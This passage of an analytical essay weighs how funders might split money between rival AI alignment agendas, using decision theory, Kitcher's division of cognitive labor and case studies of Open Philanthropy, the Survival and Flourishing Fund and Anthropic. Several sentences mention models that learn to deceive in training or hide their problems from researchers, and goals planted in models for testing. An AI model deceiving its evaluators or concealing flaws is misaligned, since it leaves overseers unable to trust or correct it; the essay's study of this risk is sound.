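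Maximality also permits a series of choices that together leave a funder worse off. Suppose a funder has set aside $10 million for theory. It may switch the money to current methods, since neither agenda is better across the whole range of probabilities. For the same reason, it may then exchange that grant for $9.9 million of theory. The funder has lost $100,000 and gained nothing. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes people must judge each choice without regard to how they reached it, which he finds less plausible than his own premises. A funder that remembers its earlier options can refuse the second switch.

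Bayesians, who want every credence to be a single number, object that the funder will have to act on some probability anyway. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes Greaves's description of the orthodox view, which is that rational people will "simply settle, by whatever means" on their credences and then compare expected values. People with the same evidence may settle on different credences, but each can still act. Someone who maximises expected value would accept the 66/34 plan only if h were about 0.30, where every division between the two agendas is equally good. A funder that follows maxmin therefore acts as if it had that credence, and a Bayesian will ask whether it believes the figure.

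The funder could also spread its credence over the whole range. Only the average would matter, because each agenda's expected value is linear in h. If every value from 0.1 to 0.7 is equally likely, the average is 0.4 and theory is best. If the likelihood instead falls steadily from a peak at 0.1 to zero at 0.7, the average is 0.3 and current methods and theory almost tie. DiGiovanni would say that the funder has no reason to choose one of these patterns over the other. In his view, having to pick something doesn't show that the evidence favours it.

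Lewis suggests treating a credence that seems arbitrary as fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. The funder then keeps a single number and has a reason to look for informative tests. DiGiovanni reads Lewis as also arguing that precise credences lead to better decisions in practice. He replies that this begs the question, because the standard for a better decision already assumes precise probabilities. DiGiovanni is defending a different way of representing belief, but Open Philanthropy used the same objection to defend buckets.

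### Which disputes call for separate budgets

An imprecise credence calls for, at most, a different decision rule. Suppose a funder gives half its money to a manager who sets h at 0.1 and half to a manager who sets it at 0.7. The first will fund current methods and the second will fund theory. This is the equal split in the table, and its worst case is 0.173 points. A single manager who planned for the whole range of h could guarantee 0.201. Spending everything on interpretability, which neither of the two managers would fund, also has a better worst case, at 0.189. So a funder that wants protection from its own uncertainty does better to plan all its grants together.

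Practical incommensurability is a better argument for separate budgets. To use maxmin, the camps have to agree on a range of credences and a table of effects. Someone who thinks such numbers have no foundation won't be satisfied with a range instead of a single figure. With separate budgets, experimentalists can choose between experiments and theorists between proofs, each by standards they trust, without having to agree on how likely it is that alignment is hard.

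As with any buckets, the funder would have to choose their sizes, and basing them on estimates of the risk each bucket would remove would mean relying on the disputed numbers again. Equal shares are arbitrary, but they don't require the funder to decide which method of reasoning is better. Whether this is worth the loss in expected value depends on how undecided the funder is. Researchers have no right to equal treatment from a foundation, so the reason to be fair to both methods is that the funder can't choose between them. A funder that has decided how much abstract arguments should count can apply that judgement to every grant.

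A funder persuaded by this argument would need one budget for work it judges mainly by experiment and another for work it judges mainly by argument, and a single agenda could receive money from both. For example, one interpretability project might test its methods by finding goals that researchers had planted in a model, while another might use mathematical arguments to work out how any capable system would represent its goals. Both projects belong to the same agenda, but an experimentalist would trust only the first.

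## Spreading money on one scale, and what buckets would add

A funder with a single budget could pay for both of these interpretability projects. Deciding to fund several lines of work is separate from deciding to give each camp its own money, although people often call both "diversification". A funder can spread its money widely and still compare every grant with every other. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing money between worldviews could be right on expected value alone, even if someone could translate all moral values into a single scale.

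### Diminishing returns

The main reason to spread money on one scale is that a large funder runs out of excellent projects of any one kind. In the footnotes to his 2016 post for what is now Coefficient Giving, Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews. A certain sum does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview and 1 unit if it goes to any of the other nine. Ten times that sum does only twice as much good. A funder with ten such sums could use them in two ways:

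- Give everything to the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units
- Give one sum to each worldview: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units

Spreading does more good even though everyone knows which worldview is best. Concentrating would do more good only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others, because doubling its results would then be worth more than everything the other nine could do. Karnofsky accepted that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The agendas in the worked example are much closer than that. If we average the optimist's and the pessimist's credences, $10 million spent on theory removes 0.289 points of risk, and the same amount spent on current methods removes 0.1675.

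Karnofsky wasn't sure that good done under different moral values could be added up on one scale, but a funder may be able to measure every alignment agenda by how much risk it removes.

The funder would do better with an uneven split, though. If the rule about tenfold spending holds at every level, the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53 per cent of the total. The funder would then achieve 15.7 units instead of 14. It could find this split only by comparing the worldviews with each other.

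Errors in the estimates can strengthen the case for spreading. Karnofsky also considers a case in which one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Spreading then achieves at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent best achieves 2 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5), or 208 units on average. Most of the difference comes from the 1,000-unit worldview, so this version of the argument depends on having good reasons to expect that such a worldview exists.

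Diminishing returns matter more to larger funders. Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made no sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. A donor that small barely affects how much the next grant to an agenda achieves, so it can give everything to whichever agenda is currently best.

They also depend on what everyone else is spending. Suppose the value of each agenda grows with the logarithm of the total spent on it, so that doubling the money always adds the same amount of value. The best division of a field's money is then proportional to the agendas' expected values, about 25 per cent for current methods, 31 per cent for interpretability and 44 per cent for theory. If other funders have already spent $5 million, $3 million and $2 million on them, in that order, a funder with another $10 million should give only about $0.1 million to current methods, $3.1 million to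 interpretability and $6.8 million to theory.

### Projects that fail together

Two projects can also be worth funding because one might work where the other fails. Whether they tend to fail together matters when projects back each other up, so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. It doesn't affect the expected total reduction in risk if each project removes its own separate share.

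Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry, that safety tests might share one mistake. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or models that learn to deceive early in training. Three techniques that are easy to add to current systems share almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

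Other pairs overlap much less. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both techniques is that models might generalise dangerously from alignment training. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice.

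A funder can take this into account by scoring combinations of grants. Suppose its credence in the hard world is 45 per cent, the average of the optimist's and the pessimist's. A project on current methods has an 80 per cent chance of producing a working safeguard in the other worlds and no chance in the hard one. A theory project has a 40 per cent chance in the hard world and a 10 per cent chance elsewhere. Overall, the theory project is about half as likely to succeed, with a 23.5 per cent chance compared with 44 per cent.

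But once the funder has paid for one project on current methods, the theory project is the better addition. It raises the chance of having at least one working safeguard from 44 to 63 per cent. A second project on current methods raises it only to 53 per cent, even if its success in the easier worlds is independent of the first's, because both projects are useless in the hard world.

### Dividing scientific labour

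Philosophers have studied a similar problem about how scientists should divide their work. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) describes chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. In the story, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

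Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. In one version, the chance that method i succeeds with n workers is pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If X-rays have a 60 per cent chance with unlimited workers, model-building has 30 per cent and k is 0.1, then about 53 out of 100 chemists should use X-rays and the rest should build models. The chance of success is then 89 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if all 100 use X-rays. With only six chemists, all of them should use X-rays, because the sixth adds more to the chance of success by joining the other five than by building models alone.

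Splitting a small field can do harm if a method achieves little until enough people work on it. In another version of Kitcher's model, returns grow slowly at first, then faster, and finally level off. If a method needs the whole community to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better method. A funder that split a small budget evenly between two agendas could likewise leave both too small to be useful.

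None of this requires separate standards of value. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to methods to reach a goal they share, a position close to that of a funder with one budget. He also shows that a community can do well without a monarch. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, some will move to the less crowded method, where they have fewer rivals. In the example above, about two thirds would use X-rays, and the chance of success would still be about 89 per cent. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) adds that an efficient division doesn't have to depend only on such an invisible hand, since institutions inside and outside science can influence it too.

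Dividing the work can also show which approach is right. Kitcher considers two theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ that add up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the result is worth u₁ if it is true and −u₁ if it is false. If enough people work on each, there is a probability p that the true theory will overcome its problems while the false one does not. This settles the matter and is worth u₂, and an inconclusive result is worth nothing. Dividing the work is better if:

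p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Kitcher's two theories could be "alignment is hard" and "alignment is not hard", with probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent. If settling the question is worth half as much as having been right all along, a funder should divide the work whenever the chance of settling it is above 20 per cent. If the probabilities were 10 and 90 per cent, dividing the work would be worse even if it was certain to settle the question. But Kitcher assumes that a theory that overcomes all its problems is true. In alignment, a method might seem to have overcome its problems because a model has learned to hide them.

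Even if returns are constant, a funder can have good reason to make several grants, because it can learn from the first where to give the rest. Suppose $1 million of interpretability research also served as the more informative safety test from the earlier example. The funder could spend that million first and then give the other $9 million to whichever agenda looked better after the result. It would expect to remove about 0.328 points of risk, compared with 0.289 if it gave everything to theory at once.

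### Buckets and expected value compared

Separate buckets do worse than a single budget, by an amount that depends mainly on how quickly returns diminish. The table below compares giving the optimist and the pessimist $5 million each, to spend by their own credences, with a single $10 million budget spent by the average of their credences. Each row lists the shares for current methods, interpretability and theory, in that order. The last column shows how much of its $10 million the single budget could lose and still do as well as the buckets.

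| Returns | Single budget | Two equal buckets | Loss from buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 / 0 / 100% | 50 / 0 / 50% | $2.1 million |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 22 / 29 / 49% | 26 / 29 / 45% | $35,000 |
| Logarithmic | 25 / 31 / 44% | 27 / 31 / 42% | $13,000 |

With constant returns, the buckets remove 0.228 points of risk instead of 0.289, a loss of about 21 per cent. With logarithmic returns, they lose almost nothing. Under Karnofsky's rule of thumb, the buckets achieve only 0.1 per cent less than the best division, while putting everything into theory would achieve 40 per cent less, so the important decision is to spread the money at all.

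The small gap under logarithmic returns arises because the two camps disagree about how much is at stake. The optimist's expected values for the three agendas add up to 0.565 and the pessimist's to 0.7525. The pessimist therefore thinks it matters about a third more how the money is spread, but equal buckets give her no extra influence. If the optimist controlled 43 per cent of the money and the pessimist 57 per cent, their combined spending would match the single budget.

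These figures also hold only if each manager ignores the other's grants. If each can see what the other is funding, the optimist will leave theory to the pessimist, and the pessimist will leave current methods to the optimist. With logarithmic returns, neither wants to change her grants once the shares reach about 29, 24 and 48 per cent. Interpretability, the second choice of both, gets much less than the 31 per cent it should, because each manager relies on the other to fund it. The loss is still small, but it rises from $13,000 to about $130,000 because the managers respond sensibly to each other.

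### Gains that fixed budgets leave unclaimed

Buckets can also waste money over time. Sempere points out that if each area's budget stays the same while the supply of good projects changes, a funder's choices will imply one exchange rate between areas this year and another next year. In his example, one year's grants imply that a unit of good in one area is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the other, but the next year's grants contradict this, so the funder could have done more good in both areas.

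Imagine an experiment bucket and a theory bucket, with a different supply of good projects in each year:

| Risk removed by another $1 million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| Theory | 0.01 points | 0.04 points |

If the theorists lend the experimentalists $1 million in the first year and get it back in the second, each bucket removes an extra 0.03 points. Both sides gain, so nobody needs to decide how much a theory result is worth compared with an experimental one.

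A commenter on Sempere's post replied that a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if it spent the same amount every year, so worldviews aren't the cause. Each bucket can solve the problem by moving its own money between years. In the table, the experimentalists could spend $1 million of next year's budget early and the theorists could save $1 million, and each would gain the same 0.03 points without a loan from the other. Sempere called this a good point but still wanted the funder's relative values to be consistent.

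Saving and borrowing don't help if one bucket has better opportunities every year. If another $1 million spent on experiments always removes 0.04 points and another $1 million spent on theory always removes 0.01, the funder has to move money between the buckets to gain anything. In a dispute about animals and people, the side that lost money would have reason to object. But the theorists here want the same outcome as the experimentalists, so they could object only by disputing the estimates.

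Loans between buckets create a further risk. The same commenter worried that if one worldview's level of alarm about AI rose every year, its bucket might keep borrowing from the farm animal bucket, even though separate buckets are partly meant to protect the farm animal worldview in case the other is completely wrong. The commenter suggested requiring the borrower to state in advance what would raise or lower that alarm. Another commenter favoured treating budgets as a kind of property that representatives of each worldview can lend or trade by agreement.

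Another reply was that Sempere's preferred solution, estimating relative values across all areas, assumes the common scale that moral uncertainty puts in doubt. This is a serious objection to using his argument against separate buckets for animals and people. It is much weaker when two alignment camps both want to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### What separate budgets might still add

A funder that scores all its grants in one way may make the same mistake in every grant. Coefficient Giving thinks that reasoning from several starting points guards against blind spots. Suppose two managers judge grants independently, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good grants and wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful ones. The results depend on whether each can approve a grant alone:

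| | Either manager can fund it | Both managers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Good grants that go unfunded | 1% | 19% |
| Harmful grants that get funded | 19% | 1% |

Separate budgets therefore work well for speculative research whose worst outcome is wasted money, and badly for work that could do serious damage. A funder with a single budget could get the same benefit by letting each manager approve some grants alone. Either way, the benefit is smaller if the managers have similar training and make the same mistakes.

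Specialists may also judge projects better than a central committee. In 2016 Karnofsky reported a "huge benefit" from having one full-time employee on each cause, with one to three others who knew enough about it to give informed feedback. An interpretability specialist may be able to tell which of two teams is better even if she can't say how likely the hard world is. But a funder can let her choose the grants and still set the size of her budget by expected value. Once a year, it could compare her weakest grants with the weakest elsewhere and move some money. Her budget would become a worldview bucket only if the funder stopped making those comparisons.

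Researchers also need to know that their funding will last. One commenter pointed out to Sempere that animal welfare groups could hardly operate for long if their funding swung between $100 million, $20 million and $300 million from year to year. Such swings are most likely when returns are constant, because a tiny change in the estimates can then move the whole budget. In an earlier example, where researchers found no hidden goals in next year's models, current methods scored 0.205 points and theory scored 0.2025. If dismissing the theorists and hiring experimentalists wasted 2 per cent of the money, moving it would lose more than it gained.

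A funder using one scale should include that cost, so it doesn't need buckets just to keep its funding stable. Sempere proposed reviewing the division of money every few years, or treating money already promised to a field differently from uncommitted money.

Separate budgets may help most when the funder wrongly thinks an agenda is nearly worthless. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had what seemed to be rigorous proof that no force was large enough to move continents. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which later turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks this was better for science than if everyone had given up. Kitcher says the same of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly released) long after most chemists had abandoned it, even though Priestley was wrong.

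A funder who compares all agendas on one scale can include the value of being able to return to a neglected agenda. But a funder who underrates an agenda will probably also underrate the chance of wanting to return to it. A guaranteed share protects the agenda from that mistake, and the share need not be large. With constant returns, a funder who reserved a tenth of the budget for current methods would lose about 4 per cent of the risk reduction achievable by funding theory alone, compared with 21 per cent for two equal buckets.

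Such a guarantee can also keep a bad idea funded for years, and no funder can afford one for every idea that most researchers reject. To decide which agendas to protect, a funder would have to estimate how likely each is to be undervalued and how much would be lost if it disappeared. Those estimates would be on the same scale as its other estimates, though people outside its usual circle could make them.

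### When one camp thinks another's work is harmful

Buckets are hardest to defend when camps expect each other's grants to increase the risk. Leike's plan needs automated researchers, but MIRI wants to stop people from building such systems, and the halt it wants might block the plan.

Suppose the optimist wants to spend $10 million on automating alignment research and the pessimist wants to spend $10 million on a campaign for a halt:

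| Points of risk removed | Optimist | Pessimist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Campaign for a halt | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the optimist and the pessimist each have their own bucket, the funder will spend $20 million on a combination of projects that they both expect to achieve nothing. With constant returns, the optimist would expect 0.38 points from spending the same money on interpretability, and the pessimist would expect 0.43. A funder that averaged their credences would fund neither project while better grants were available.

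The funder could instead keep the buckets and let each camp veto grants it considers harmful. That would prevent the waste, but a pessimist who thinks nearly all work on current methods speeds up AI development could block the entire agenda. On a common scale, her objection would count without being decisive. If the optimist expects a grant to remove 0.23 points of risk and the pessimist expects it to add 0.05, the average of their estimates is still a reduction of 0.09 points, which the funder can compare with what the money would achieve elsewhere.

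## How funders and laboratories have handled rival agendas

Open Philanthropy had no firmly articulated divisions beyond the three worldviews in its 2018 post, according to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there. She was answering a question about whether the funder also used buckets within its main cause areas, such as separate ones for grants that assumed advanced AI would come soon and grants that assumed it would take longer, or for policy grants and research grants.

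In that post, Open Philanthropy expected to have a "cluster" of long-term buckets but planned to judge every grant in the cluster by how much it improved the odds of a good long-term future. Alignment agendas would therefore have competed under the same standard.

Cotra added that grants under the same worldview can differ in important ways that are hard to quantify. Staff may find out much sooner whether one project is working than another. They may find it easier to fool themselves about some projects, or feel that the case for a project relies too heavily on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. She said such considerations could affect how much the funder gave. The funder would still compare these grants on one scale and adjust by judgement, so an experimentalist's doubts about theory could have some influence without a separate budget.

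### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The funder's grants to MIRI show how it dealt with an agenda that its advisers mostly doubted. In 2016, MIRI's main research programme was Agent Foundations, which was highly theoretical. Much of its recent work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

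Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for some of its best recent results and received five. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then discussed it for a full day.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper won praise and another received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They disagreed more about whether the agenda was worth pursuing. Most didn't think solving its problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, but some thought versions of it could be very valuable. Christiano, who had been thinking about such topics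 the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy therefore held its low opinion of the agenda's potential only tentatively.

There was a strong consensus among the advisers that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This is a judgement about an agenda's effect under one hypothesis, like an entry in the table of effects but without a percentage. The advisers could agree on it without agreeing on how likely the hypothesis was.

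MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

A theorist might also have questioned Open Philanthropy's standard. Its staff and advisers had the intuition that safety research works best when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning, and MIRI had little hands-on experience in that field. This resembles the dispute about method that makes a shared calculation seem unfair.

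Open Philanthropy responded by giving MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have closed much of its funding gap. It made the grant partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and expected MIRI to find it harder than other groups to attract traditional funders. It also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. These reasons can all be compared on a single scale, by what the next dollar would achieve. But Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review, and those two reasons have little to do with the effect of additional money.

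| Year of grant | Amount | Period | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff, after the technical review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee, by averaging votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee, by averaging votes |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because of one review. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a highly regarded machine learning researcher interested in AI safety was very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, its approach to logical uncertainty. The advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

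This is ordinary expected value reasoning, under which a funder can prefer a grant it expects to fail. The funder also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had already made several other grants in the field.

### Averaging votes

By 2019 a committee of staff and outside advisers was setting the grant amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read and discussed the grantees' material, then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes, rather than deciding by majority or consensus, so that members could still act on their individual judgement.

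Open Philanthropy wrote in both *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and its 2020 equivalent that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the committee's aggregated judgements had set the final figure. Yet the amount rose considerably. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60 per cent of its expected budget. Readers cannot tell from the average of the votes why members wanted to give more.

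Averaging votes on how to spend money has the same effect as giving each voter an equal bucket. If returns were constant, averaging the optimist's and the pessimist's votes would split the money equally between current methods and theory, whereas averaging their credences would favour spending it all on theory.

The committee still had features of both a single budget and separate budgets, because members discussed every grantee together and could change their votes after hearing the others' evidence. Averaging votes also gives members a reason to exaggerate, as averaging their credences does. Suppose five members are dividing $10 million, and four vote to give a theory group $3 million. The fifth thinks the group should get $2 million. If she votes for that amount, the group gets the average of $2.8 million, but if she votes for nothing, it gets $2.4 million, which is closer to what she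 wants.

Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment, and replaced it with two grantmaking teams in February 2022.

### Giving recommenders their own influence

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closer to using buckets. It uses the "S-process", a simulation Tallinn developed with Oliver Habryka and Andrew Critch. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, a small group of recommenders reads the applications and works with the funders, who have the final say.

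Each recommender states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar is worth 10 points at laboratory X and 5 at laboratory Y, and that the value of another dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million for both. Her first $500,000 should all go to X, because until then another dollar is worth more there than the first dollar at Y. She should split anything beyond that so that another dollar is worth the same at both. If she has $800,000, X should get $600,000 and Y $200,000.

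Tallinn does something similar for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them allocate another dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) explains that the algorithm can then calculate how a larger budget would be divided among the recommenders and which applicants would receive it. Nobody has to state a credence in the hard world, and an experimentalist doesn't have to persuade a theorist that a grant is good.

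This resembles giving each recommender a bucket, except that no recommender has a guaranteed share. Tallinn instead compares, on a single scale, the value of letting each recommender allocate the next dollar. The recommenders also discuss applications with each other, and the group changes from round to round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that each track's share of the money was flexible. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks: a main track, one on using AI to strengthen freedom, and one on fairness. The fund had expected the freedom track to recommend $2–4 million, but its three members recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the six members of the main track. The fund reported that recommenders had often assessed applications outside their own tracks, so the tracks were less separate than planned.

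The fund also created a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's stated values with equal influence. This is close to maximising a weighted sum of the camps' expected values. It recommended $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, so the round used individual and combined judgements side by side. Four recipients show how differently they could come out:

| Recommended funding | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
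|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
| John Wentworth's research | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $258,000 |

MIRI got almost all its support from the freedom track and none from the simulated average. This suggests that individual influence helped an organisation that a few people valued highly, but the difference may have other causes. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI sat on the main track and may have had to recuse themselves, which could explain that track's small figure and may also have affected the average. The simulated average could also have placed some value on MIRI but ranked other uses of a limited sum higher. Tallinn would pay $1,392,000, most of MIRI's money, only if MIRI raised the same amount from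 other donors by the end of 2025.

The fund designed the process to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone likes. This protects unusual research but may let harmful projects through. If twelve recommenders each wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful grants, and their mistakes are independent, about 72 per cent of harmful grants will have at least one supporter. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant but can't veto it. At least two disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and the fund still listed it. Tallinn's final say and the fund's own management provide some protection against harmful grants. Habryka says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he is proud of the process but thinks the fund has been "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows.

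For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has set up independent rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an expected $2–4 million. Those recommenders see only applications to their own round, but in the main round everyone can assess every eligible application, whichever track it was meant for. About 86 per cent of the fund's money in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so the fund could have separated alignment agendas too. It has instead reserved its strictest divisions for causes such as animal welfare, where differences in values are much more plausible.

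### Anthropic's portfolio

An AI company that does its own research faces a similar choice when it assigns staff and computing power. In 2023 Anthropic described a "portfolio approach", in which one research programme would be useful across its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It contrasted this with the approach of researchers who hold strong opinions about the nature of the risk, and said even the near-term behaviour of AI systems was very hard to predict.

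The same project in Anthropic's portfolio can be useful in several scenarios, for different reasons, and Anthropic doesn't assign a separate team to each one. A better training method might make a system safe in an intermediate scenario. In a pessimistic scenario, the method would fail, but Anthropic would count repeated failures as a key sign that the problem can't be solved. Tests of a model's safety could reassure people in an optimistic scenario and help convince them of the danger in a pessimistic one.

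The earlier table of effects leaves out this kind of value, because it lists improving current methods as having no effect in the hard world. Suppose failed attempts there would help persuade governments to halt development, removing 0.1 points of risk per $10 million. The pessimist's estimate for current methods would then rise from 0.105 to 0.175 points. She would still prefer theory, but a funder that gave each scenario its own bucket might overlook this benefit, because the manager for the pessimistic scenario would have no reason to fund a method she expected to fail.

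Anthropic made it a top priority to find out which scenario it was in, and described its plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more. This is diversification on one scale, because Anthropic aims at the same outcome in every scenario and can move effort between projects as the evidence changes.

But the portfolio covers more levels of difficulty than methods of reasoning. Anthropic relied mainly on experiments and considered access to frontier models essential. Someone who thinks nobody should build more capable systems until a theory of alignment exists could object that the portfolio excludes their agenda, no matter how pessimistic its worst scenario is. An outside funder could support both Anthropic's kind of research and a campaign for a halt, but Anthropic can't easily do both while developing frontier models.

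### From practice to principle

Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Anthropic all spread their effort across alignment agendas without giving each one a protected budget. When Open Philanthropy and the fund divided influence, they divided it among individual voters and recommenders. This suggests that experienced institutions have found ways to fund work they doubt without treating it as a separate worldview, but it doesn't show that they were right to do so.

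A funder's grants are weak evidence of the reasoning behind them. When returns diminish, a single budget and two equal buckets can lead to almost the same grants, and real grants also depend on which teams happen to apply. Grants to an organisation are an imperfect record of support for an agenda, because the organisation's agenda can change. MIRI added a machine learning agenda to its theoretical one in 2016, and ten years later it was calling for a halt to AI development.

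There are also no results to judge the methods by. Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million, and nobody knows how much they changed the risk of catastrophe. Even a great success wouldn't prove that the funder had chosen well, because a poor decision can turn out well by luck.

The institutions had people in common. Amodei and Olah advised Open Philanthropy in 2016 and later joined Anthropic. Soares ran MIRI when it received the first grant, and nine years later helped recommend the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. If all these institutions handled rival agendas in similar ways, this overlap may be part of the reason.

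Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI shows how hard it is to use a common scale. After 12 reviewers, a day-long meeting and about 100 hours of Dewey's time, Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the figure that would most accurately signal its attitude.
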